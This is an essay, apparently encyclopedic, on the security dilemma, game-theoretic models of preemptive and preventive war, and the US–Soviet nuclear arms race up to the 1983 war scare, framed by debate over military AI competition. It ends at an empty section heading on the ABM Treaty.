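# The security dilemma and fear of disarming strikes in military AI competition

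## The security dilemma and the logic of striking first

The security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, which may leave both worse off. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain why governments that want nothing from each other still arm against each other, and sometimes fight. The dilemma is sharpest in nuclear strategy. A nuclear state deters attack through its second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive a first attack and could still inflict unacceptable damage. It loses that protection if a rival becomes able to carry out a disarming strike, a first attack meant to destroy an opponent's ability to retaliate. The state may act as though it has already lost that protection even if the rival only appears to be gaining this ability.

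Military AI has reopened the subject because analysts disagree on whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. Most of the theory they use predates AI and grew out of the study of railways, battleships and missiles. It explains how a fear can do damage even if no one has shown it to be correct.

### Arming for safety

The political scientist John Herz gave the dilemma its name. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to anarchy, which here means only that no higher authority stands above the groups concerned. Such groups worry about attack and domination, so they gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. No group ever feels entirely safe, so they all keep gathering power, even if none of them is an aggressor. Herz thought the atom bomb had produced an extreme case of a dilemma as old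 as human society.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He began with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too, because the worst outcome is to stay at his post after someone else has left and eat nothing. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed among armed neighbours.

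Jervis found the same ranking in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line to Seistan, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but that was still much better than letting Russia build alone. Its author therefore favoured building. He never mentioned that neither side might build, and he took for granted that a British railway was defensive and a Russian one offensive.

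Jervis thinks the severity of the security dilemma depends most on how much harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and was wrong. A state that could survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement has time to see what the other side does, but one that could not must react to the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was secure enough to tolerate a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain, which would make waiting reckless.

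The first of the theory's last two variables is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The second is whether the weapons that protect a state can be told apart from those that threaten its neighbours. Jervis combined these variables to describe four possible worlds, each with a nuclear version.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
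|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 comes close. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. Most of history. Nuclear version: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side can hunt down. | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: missile submarines that the other side cannot hunt down. |

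The table's nuclear entries reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. No state can defend its cities against a large nuclear attack, but the attacker's knowledge that its own cities would be destroyed in return protects them. Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. A shield over a state's own cities therefore counts as offensive, as does a warhead accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos, because each lets its owner escape retaliation. Small technical changes can also move the superpowers from one box of the table to another. For example, if each land-based missile carries several separately aimed warheads, one attacking missile can destroy more than one on the ground, so whoever fires first has the advantage.

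A method of finding submarines would have a similar effect on the safest of the four worlds. Jervis considered that unlikely in 1978, but he warned that a government that knows it would never exploit such a method will tend to assume its rival knows this too, and will continue its anti-submarine programme without expecting to frighten anyone.

Beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Before 1914 European leaders thought that attack had a great advantage, and they raced to mobilise. The war showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis argues that Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood this. In the 1950s decision-makers made the opposite mistake and underestimated how vulnerable bombers and early missiles were. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if they had known, because they would have felt more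 pressure to shoot first.

### Schelling's game of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling tried to model that pressure, asking whether two players who both prefer peace could reason each other into war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined the idea that a small initial chance of attack might grow as each player came to fear the other's fear. The analysis reappeared in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, and a later edition (Schelling, 1980) illustrates it with a householder who meets a burglar downstairs. Each may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to. Between states, an attack made in the belief that the opponent is about to strike is called a preemptive attack.

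A simple version of the dilemma has four outcomes for each state. It loses nothing if there is peace. If it strikes an unprepared rival, it loses *c*, since even a successful war brings losses. If it waits and is struck, it loses *v*. If both states attack at once, each loses *m*. The losses are assumed to be ordered 0 < *c* < *m* < *v*, so each state prefers peace to war but would rather strike first than be struck.

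Now let *p* be the chance, in one state's estimate, that the rival will attack. Waiting costs that state *pv* on average. Striking costs it (1 − *p*)*c* + *pm*. Striking is cheaper when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *v* − *m*).

This expression reflects the losses from two possible mistakes. A state loses *c* if it attacks a rival that meant to stay at peace, and it loses *v* − *m* more than it had to if it holds back and the rival attacks. Schelling gives a general version of the rule in a footnote and interprets it the same way, as a comparison between the loss from wrongly attacking and the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

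If *c* = 10, *m* = 60 and *v* = 100, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent. A government that thinks peace is four times as likely as war is then on the verge of attacking, even though both it and its rival prefer peace to any other outcome. If the government hides its missiles better or moves them to sea, so that its loss from being struck first falls from 100 to 65, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 67 per cent. The rival's intentions and the government's estimate of them have not changed, but the government can now tolerate a fear of attack that would earlier have led it to strike.

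Schelling also made this case for survivable forces to a military readership. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for *Air Force Magazine*, he wanted a deterrent that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Less comfortably, he thought a state should sometimes visibly blunt its own capacity for surprise, or pay to improve its enemy's warning system, if it could. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

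Schelling wrote in the same book that attention to surprise attack may reverse the answer that ordinary disarmament thinking gives about limits on missile numbers. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. A full first strike would leave the victim with about 10 missiles if each side started with 20, and about 100 if each started with 200. If 10 are too few for a convincing retaliation, the smaller forces are the more tempting targets.

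In Schelling's model, fear of the other side's fear has a weaker effect than the burglar story suggests. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally, whether through madness, misjudgement or an accident with the launch orders, then looked for a way that mutual suspicion could multiply the danger and found none. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, the value of peace falls to 0.64, but both players still choose it. At 80 per cent, both attack at once. There is no range in between where suspicion builds on itself, because either the original danger is enough to make someone attack, or the players can see that it is not and have nothing further to fear.

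He could bring the spiral back only by dropping the assumption that both sides choose calmly and with good information. Nervousness can start it. The burglar sees the householder's hand shaking, his own hand begins to shake, and each becomes more likely to shoot. Errors in a warning system can also start it, even if everyone stays calm. The system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget a state can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When the danger of attack rises, a sensible government tells its operators to require less evidence before responding. That makes a false alarm more likely, so the government becomes more dangerous to its rival, which then loosens its own criteria. Two states that each begin with a 15 per cent estimate, below the threshold of 20, can push each other over it this way even if both act sensibly.

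Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis, depends on forces that can survive a first strike and on warning and communication good enough that each side knows roughly what the other is doing. States can easily spend heavily on survivable forces while neglecting warning and communication.

### When no peaceful bargain will hold

In the game above, neither side would attack a rival that was certain not to attack. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought this made the problem too easy. If two states want to attack only when they expect to be attacked, they have a coordination problem, and he found it far-fetched that two governments could not resolve it by talking. His own example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither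 can trust the other enough to turn his back, and repeated dealings do not help because the one who wrongly trusts the other is killed.

Fearon turned this into a condition on bargaining. Take two states, A and B, in a dispute over something they can divide. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning a war if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if it strikes second. Let *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> be what a war would cost each side, as a fraction of the value of the thing in dispute. No peaceful division can enforce itself when

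*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub>.

A first-strike advantage rules out a peaceful division only if the gain in the odds of winning from moving first exceeds both sides' combined costs of war. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 100, whoever attacks first wins seven times in ten, and war costs each side 15. Each side can expect 70 − 15 = 55 from a surprise attack, so each will keep the peace only for a share of at least 55. Those shares add up to 110, but there are only 100 to divide. Moving first raises a side's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 points, while the combined costs are 30. If war cost each side 25, each would settle for 45, and any division that gave each side between 45 and 55 would hold.

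In the first case, a war would destroy 30 of the 100, so many ways of dividing the 100 would leave both states better off than fighting. But the states have no way to ensure that any such agreement would last.

In Fearon's account, an "offensive advantage" creates this problem only if it improves the attacker's odds of winning. A technology that reduces the losses and expense of attacking narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, but it does not create the gunslingers' incentive to shoot first. A technology that makes stalemate less likely, and both total victory and total defeat more likely, may even discourage war among states that care mainly about survival. The claim that a new weapon favours the attacker is therefore of little use until someone specifies which kind of advantage is meant.

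### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. People confuse it with preemption, in which a state attacks because it believes its opponent is about to attack. A state that attacks preventively may be quite sure that its opponent won't attack for years, but it fears that the balance of power is shifting against it. Fearon thought preventive motives were more common and important than preemptive ones. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

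A commitment problem prevents the two states from making a deal that would spare both a war. The rising state could promise not to abuse its future strength, but it cannot bind itself not to use an advantage it will have later. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would like such a guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state had become dominant.

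Fearon's model shows how large the difficulty is. Suppose two states dispute something that yields 1 a year forever, and both value next year's yield at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. B, the declining state, has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. War costs B 2, and the winner takes everything.

If B fights now, it can expect 7 − 2 = 5. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1, so A will leave B just enough to match that, a tenth of the yield each year. Even if A gives B the entire yield this year, B gets 1 now plus 0.9 in discounted future yields, or 1.9 in all, so it attacks. Both states would have done better under a permanent division that gave B six-tenths of the yield. That division is worth 6 to B and 4 to A, more than either could expect from a war today, but next year A could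 get far more than 4 by breaking it.

The speed of the change matters a great deal. If B's chances fell by five points a year, from 70 to 30 over eight years, then on the same figures A could always offer B enough in the current year to make waiting worthwhile, which would leave room for peace. If the same decline happened in one year, A could not offer enough.

States in Fearon's model do not misread each other, whereas in the dilemma described by Herz and Jervis, much of the conflict comes from uncertainty about motives. Fearon's declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" even though it does not expect to be attacked later. He thought German leaders in 1914 reasoned partly along these lines about Russia. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it would have pushed harder in the Balkans, and a Russian promise not to do so would have been too obviously unenforceable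 to be worth proposing. He thought this preventive logic made Berlin more willing to run risks but did not produce the war on its own.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) described the same trap from the side of a state that is only temporarily strong. To avert an attack, its weaker opponent must promise it at least as much over time as it could seize today. If the shift in power is large and fast, the opponent will want to break that promise once it is strong. The stronger state foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

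Powell went on to argue that preemptive and preventive attacks share one mechanism, although they operate on different timescales. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of his reasoning, a state that holds its fire when striking first brings a big advantage lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a very large and very rapid shift in power. The state that waits is therefore a declining state, as in preventive war, but it declines much faster.

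The model implies that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, since that removes its rival's reason to attack. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too.

### Lasting, reversible and uncertain leads

Rivals in military technology compete largely for a lead, and the danger depends on what kind of lead they think is at stake.

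A state facing a rival's lasting lead is in the position of Fearon's declining state. It can expect worse terms every year, with no recovery, so it has reason to act early, before the lead matures. That need not mean war; the same reasoning could lead to a crash programme or sabotage. Writers on the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, have taken up this argument, including in the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. The leader can do little to reassure its rival by announcing good intentions, even sincere ones, because it would also have to bind its successors, and Jervis noted that no government can do that.

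When an advantage is reversible, meaning the rival can remove it by copying, repairing, hiding or building countermeasures, the laggard can wait and the pressure to act falls on the leader. The leader is now Powell's temporarily strong state, and it has reason to extract concessions or use force while the advantage lasts. This incentive is stronger the faster the rival catches up. As in the arithmetic above, a leader losing five points a year can accept a settlement, while one that expects to lose forty points by next year may not find any settlement good enough.

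The laggard can be patient only if it can survive until it catches up. If the leader could use a two-year lead to destroy the laggard's missiles, the prospect of catching up in the third year would not protect the laggard. For the laggard, a short lead that permits a disarming strike is as bad as a permanent one. Jervis's point about the danger of misplaced trust applies here too, and it suggests that protected retaliatory forces do more to calm a technology race than any estimate of how long the lead will last.

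Some leads are impossible to measure. Jervis observes that states usually calculate conservatively, and that where attack has the advantage they cannot wait for unambiguous evidence that a rival is building something new. So they plan for the worst plausible case, as American planners did during the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. A doubtful estimate is enough to meet Schelling's threshold of 20 per cent, because a government can reach it without believing that an attack is coming, so long as it cannot rule one out with much confidence.

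It would help if the leader could prove what it has, but Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia to explain why it often will not. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia, and its chief of staff put the chances of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan could not correct them, because Russia would not have believed mere assertions, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. The same problem should arise for any lead that depends on a method the rival could counter once it understood how the method worked.

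Uncertainty encourages governments to plan for the worst, but they do not always do so. In 1904, the Russians refused to compromise because they did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. Governments can stumble into war by underestimating a rival's hidden strength as well as by exaggerating it.

### How rarely states preempt

Preemptive wars hardly ever seem to happen, which is the obvious objection to much of this. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, gives the reason that most theorists would. The gain from moving first rarely exceeds the losses from fighting, so Fearon's extreme condition is rarely met. Fearon doubted that even 1914 met it. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had held them, with the same weapons, through years of peace. In the July crisis, the military case for moving first came up late, and leaders weighed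 it to the end against the political damage of looking like the aggressor.

This is a good objection to the claim that fear of a first strike causes wars by itself. It does not rule out a weaker claim, which Fearon accepts, that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides can live with and so makes other disputes harder to resolve. In the example above, war costs each side 15. If the contest is even and attacking first brings no advantage, any division between 35 and 65 would hold. If the first mover wins six times in ten, the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but there is much less room for misjudgement or bluffing.

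The rarity of preemptive war is also weak evidence about arming. Jervis separated two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is whether existing forces give an advantage to the side that strikes first, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The second is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar that the rival spends on attack, which affects whether states race to arm in peacetime. Two states can be far from attacking each other and still build up forces for decades, each replacing whatever the other has made vulnerable. The superpowers replaced their exposed bombers and missiles partly because strategists had come to understand the danger of leaving them exposed. That spending may be part of the reason preemptive war has been rare.

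## The nuclear rivalry of the United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1983

The Cold War arms race is better documented than any other, and historians can now read some of both sides' secret records. It offers a test of two claims. One is that a state with a temporary lead will want to attack before the lead runs out. The other is that fear of a disarming strike keeps rivals arming long after each can destroy the other.

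### Four years of monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials knew the monopoly would not last. The United States was in the position of Powell's temporarily strong state, yet it never attacked. An attack in the first few years would not have been very effective, since the country had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948.

Some Americans wanted a preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned the speech and the Air Force suspended the general. Both men spoke a year after the first Soviet test, when the American lead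 was still large but visibly shrinking. Fearon's model would predict such arguments at that point.

The government had already considered the idea in secret. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy review that State and Defense department officials finished in April 1950, weighed four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war soon, and building up strength quickly. Supporters of war thought the Soviet Union was already fighting the West by every means short of open battle and held back its armies only out of expediency. Some added that democracies could not mobilise against Soviet expansion without the shock of a war. *NSC 68* called this a powerful argument in the light of history but rejected it.

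Their first reason was that the United States could attack only with atomic weapons, and they did not expect those to make Moscow surrender. The Soviet army could still occupy most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would wreck the allies America wanted to protect. They also thought a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and even more people abroad, making it hard to build a stable order afterwards. Even victory would do little to settle the ideological contest.

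The drafters ruled out preventive attack but allowed a preemptive one if a Soviet attack was demonstrably on its way or about to begin. They saw that modern weapons made striking first more valuable, and they wanted American forces ready to strike before the Soviet attack arrived, if possible.

They also did not want to use the lead to coerce Moscow. They valued it because it would deter the Soviet Union for a few years while the West rearmed, and so postpone the danger they foresaw for 1954, when the Soviet Union might have enough bombs to cripple the United States. They were just as wary of giving up the lead, because an agreement on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which might then attack Western Europe with its conventional forces.

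The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on 29 August 1949, when it tested a bomb that closely followed a design its spies had passed on from inside the American project. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Wolk, 2000) describes how the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred for a while to believe that the Soviets had merely had a laboratory accident. The Soviet army also threatened America's allies. NSC 68 reported the Joint Chiefs' judgement that Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe in 1950, except perhaps Scandinavia and the Iberian Peninsula. This threat partly made up for the nuclear deterrent that Moscow lacked.

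So an attack on the Soviet Union was tempting, but the drafters rejected it. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because their first reason was that an attack would not work. No one knows what they would have done with a weapon that could disarm the Soviet Union in a single strike. They insisted that their moral and political reasons mattered as much as the military ones, but they never had to rely on those reasons to reject a plan that seemed likely to succeed.

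### Bombers on exposed bases

The same drafters feared a disarming strike against the United States. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a very heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and NSC 68 warned that a "decisive initial attack" might in time become possible.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, spent the early 1950s studying where the United States should keep its bombers. Bases near the Soviet Union saved money, because the cost of bombers and the tankers that refuel them rises faster and faster with the distance the bombers have to fly. But the Soviet Union could deliver something like 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on those bases as on targets in America, with hardly any warning. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) recounts that the Air Force decided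 early in the decade to bring many bombers home and use the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling. An attack on a base that only served returning aircraft would not stop a bomber from completing one retaliatory mission.

In that essay, which *Foreign Affairs* printed in shortened form in January 1959, Wohlstetter argued that two nuclear powers do not automatically deter each other. He wrote that deterrence requires the ability to strike second, and that having as many weapons as the enemy does not guarantee this ability. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by those missiles, even in its own heavily protected shelter.

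Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Failing at any one of these would prevent effective retaliation. The new Polaris submarines would be good at surviving, but the enemy could jam their communications or destroy the centres that sent the orders. Spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because an extra base cost much more than the extra missile needed to hit it. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and the missile that destroyed it perhaps 16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

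He was scathing about Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles that Washington was sending to Europe in answer to Soviet rockets. They reassured allies, but they were within easy reach of Soviet forces, and their crews could not keep them loaded with liquid oxygen for long. Because nobody could recall the missiles after launch, leaders would wait for clearer evidence of an attack than they needed to send up bombers. Moscow had good reason to notice that such missiles were more useful for striking first than for retaliating.

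Wohlstetter thought that even a Soviet government that was not reckless might strike first. If its leaders feared a disastrous defeat elsewhere, or an American attack, striking first might look to them like the smaller risk. Schelling was modelling the same fear of attack that year.

By about 1960 the Air Force kept a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The government put its newer missiles in submarines and underground silos, and withdrew the Thor and Jupiter missiles in 1963.

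The Soviet bombers were much more vulnerable, although most RAND analysts assumed that such a secretive country had hidden and protected its airfields. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, show that this assumption was wrong. In a project called Wringer, the United States had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and used their accounts and aerial photographs to map Soviet military sites. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew the results, called the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" and wrote in 1960 that they had no alert force and took six to eight hours just to load.

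Soviet secrecy hid this weakness from most writers on the nuclear balance. They imagined a well-protected force that might strike at any time, and advised accordingly.

### The missile gap

Secrecy had a similar effect on estimates of Soviet missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. These were forecasts of what Soviet factories could produce, but the public debate treated them as forecasts of what Moscow would build. Starting in the summer of 1960, Corona satellites photographed the whole country, as Long and Green describe. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, when it actually had four.

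John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In March 1961, six months before that estimate, his administration sped up the Minuteman land-based missile and Polaris submarine programs, and it did not reverse that decision afterwards. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained this in a speech that year. In 1961, he said, the Soviet Union had the capacity for a large build-up, and the United States had to insure against one because missiles take years to build. Moscow turned out not to have planned one. With better information, he said, the United States would have built a smaller force, and its larger force had since encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own. McNamara was describing the kind of worst-case planning that Jervis identified, though the explanation also suited him because he had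 a large arsenal to justify. Wohlstetter's reasoning supports McNamara's choice of missiles based in silos and submarines, which were hard to destroy. It does less to explain why the United States needed so many after satellites had found so few Soviet missiles.

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. Soviet leaders now knew that the Americans had discovered how weak Soviet forces were. A year later the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians give several motives for that decision, including closing the gap with the United States cheaply. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

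### Tracking the forces that were supposed to survive

The United States and the Soviet Union continued their nuclear arms race between 1969 and 1979, even though neither seemed able to disarm the other. Many scholars hold that competition should lose its point in that situation, a view they call the theory of the nuclear revolution. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* disputes the theory, and its central puzzle is why the race continued. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a scholarly discussion of the book, takes up the same puzzle.

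Part of the answer may be that the forces were less secure than they seemed. Most analysts considered submarines the safest, but Long and Green describe an American effort to follow Soviet ones, which began to work well in the late 1960s. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so to threaten the United States they had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid hydrophones on the seabed to listen for them. Changes in temperature and pressure with depth bend sound towards a layer of the ocean where it can carry for hundreds of miles. The hydrophones gave a submarine's rough position, and a quiet American submarine then followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with Soviet submarines they were following at least three times.

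The US Navy had been tracking missile submarines for about a decade by 1978, when Jervis thought it unlikely that anyone would find a way to do so.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class of submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. It kept them in areas analysts called bastions, where its own navy could guard them and the water was too shallow for long-range listening. The Americans responded with ships that towed long arrays of hydrophones, with other hydrophones they could lay at short notice and, according to published accounts, with taps on Soviet naval cables. David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines on very short notice. Moscow had a spy ring inside the US Navy, and Owen Coté, a scholar of submarine warfare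 whom Long and Green cite, thinks Soviet behaviour in these years shows that Moscow took the threat seriously.

The United States next sought to target Soviet mobile land-based missiles. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed a road-mobile intercontinental missile, a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. The standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Analysts could listen to the convoys' radio traffic and learn over time which roads and launch sites they used. If that gave only a rough location, the United States would have had to blanket the area with nuclear warheads before the launcher drove away. A stealthy drone meant to watch the missiles continuously never entered service.

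None of this shows that an American first strike would have worked, and Long and Green take no position on whether it would have. Even meeting the more ambitious standard would have left a quarter of the mobile missiles intact. In the largely admiring *Article Review 41* (2015), Ross warns that sceptics will object to how often the argument relies on words such as "likely" and "could have". The evidence is much firmer on submarines than on mobile missiles, where the results are still mostly secret. It does support the view that Soviet planners had good reason to doubt their second-strike capability, and that they changed where their submarines sailed in a way that fits such doubts. Longer-range missiles would have been attractive in any case, so the bastions alone do not prove fear.

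### RYaN and Able Archer

Soviet fears from the early 1980s are easier to document. In March and May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, printed the speeches from KGB files in Ukraine. The effort that followed was called RYaN, from the Russian for nuclear missile attack.

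A February 1983 instruction gave KGB stations abroad twenty tasks, including finding out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood was in the blood banks and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive considers many of these very poor indicators of an attack. The programme was close to Schelling's loosened warning system, because officers who are ordered to report regularly on signs of war, in instructions marked as gravely important, will tend to find some.

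American actions added to Soviet fears of an attack. In the spring of 1983 forty US Navy ships held an exercise in the Pacific, and aircraft made a mock bombing run over an island with a Soviet military site. The United States partly intended such operations to unsettle Moscow. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Andropov, by now the Soviet leader, believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles fired from the United States. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system reported an American launch. The Conversation recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and ignored the report.

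From 7 to 11 November NATO staffs ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which a war in Europe escalated to nuclear strikes. The claim that it almost started a real war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for an attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel outside the intelligence agencies, took a similar view after conducting more than 75 interviews and reviewing hundreds of documents. According to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015), the board concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* goes further and claims that the world was on the brink of nuclear war.

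Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found in archives of former Warsaw Pact countries that RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983. He notes that later authors have mostly repeated Gordievsky, and that the documents Gordievsky smuggled out show that RYaN existed but do not connect it to Able Archer. Soviet memoirs do not mention the exercise. Vladimir Kryuchkov, then head of KGB espionage, thought the most dangerous episode of the decade was the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Miles adds that historians who use Eastern archives tend to be calmer about 1983 than those who rely on Western ones.

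The best evidence against him is military. Western intelligence reported that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to delivery units and suspended most flights. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, remembered going on combat alert. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for war. Ustinov was campaigning against the Pershings at the time, so he had good reason to make NATO look reckless. A confidential General Staff journal for Soviet officers, which carried the same complaint three months later, is harder to dismiss.

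The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, and Miles accepts that Andropov worried about war through miscalculation. The records are consistent with a government that thought war had become more likely and told people to watch for it, but they do not show that it was preparing to fire first. Luck and judgement may have helped prevent escalation. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the readiness of his own forces.

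In July 1981, Andropov told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. This is the position of Fearon's declining state, which fears the peace it will have to accept. Ronald Reagan was baffled by any such fear, and days after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in America intended one.

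### Services, firms and elections

Many scholars doubt that fear explains much of the arms buildup. They argue that the armed services wanted budgets, firms wanted contracts and politicians wanted to look strong, and that all of them could cite the Soviet threat as a respectable reason. In a Texas National Security Review roundtable on Green's book, Sagan asked for more attention to bureaucracies and Sarkar to the defence industry.

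They have considerable evidence. NSC 68 was alarming, but Wolk notes that the government had neither formally approved it nor carried it out when the Korean War began in June 1950. The government released the money only because of the war. Estimates of Soviet missiles also tended to follow the interests of whoever made them. In June 1961 the agreed American estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence, whose service would build the missiles to match them, thought there were more, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* shows that the Air Force's supporters agreed with Wohlstetter about surprise attack and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming", even though he had argued that seeking safety through sheer numbers would fail.

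Green attributes the Carter administration's harder nuclear posture in the 1970s to new American interpretations of Soviet doctrine and civil defence, rather than to a new Soviet weapon.

Domestic interests explain the scale of the spending better than its direction. A service that only wanted a bigger budget had no need to pull its bombers back from overseas bases, and American contractors do not explain why Soviet submarines stayed close to home. Still, the two explanations are hard to separate. Polaris addressed a real vulnerability and also gave the Navy a share of the nuclear mission. Long and Green leave open whether the tracking programmes reflected deliberate policy or organisational habit. The missile gap is probably the clearest case of domestic influence, since the fear that had justified the build-up largely disappeared in 1961 but the build-up continued. Fear seems to have determined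 which programmes officials could defend, and domestic politics strongly influenced how much they bought.

### Survivable forces and the ABM Treaty

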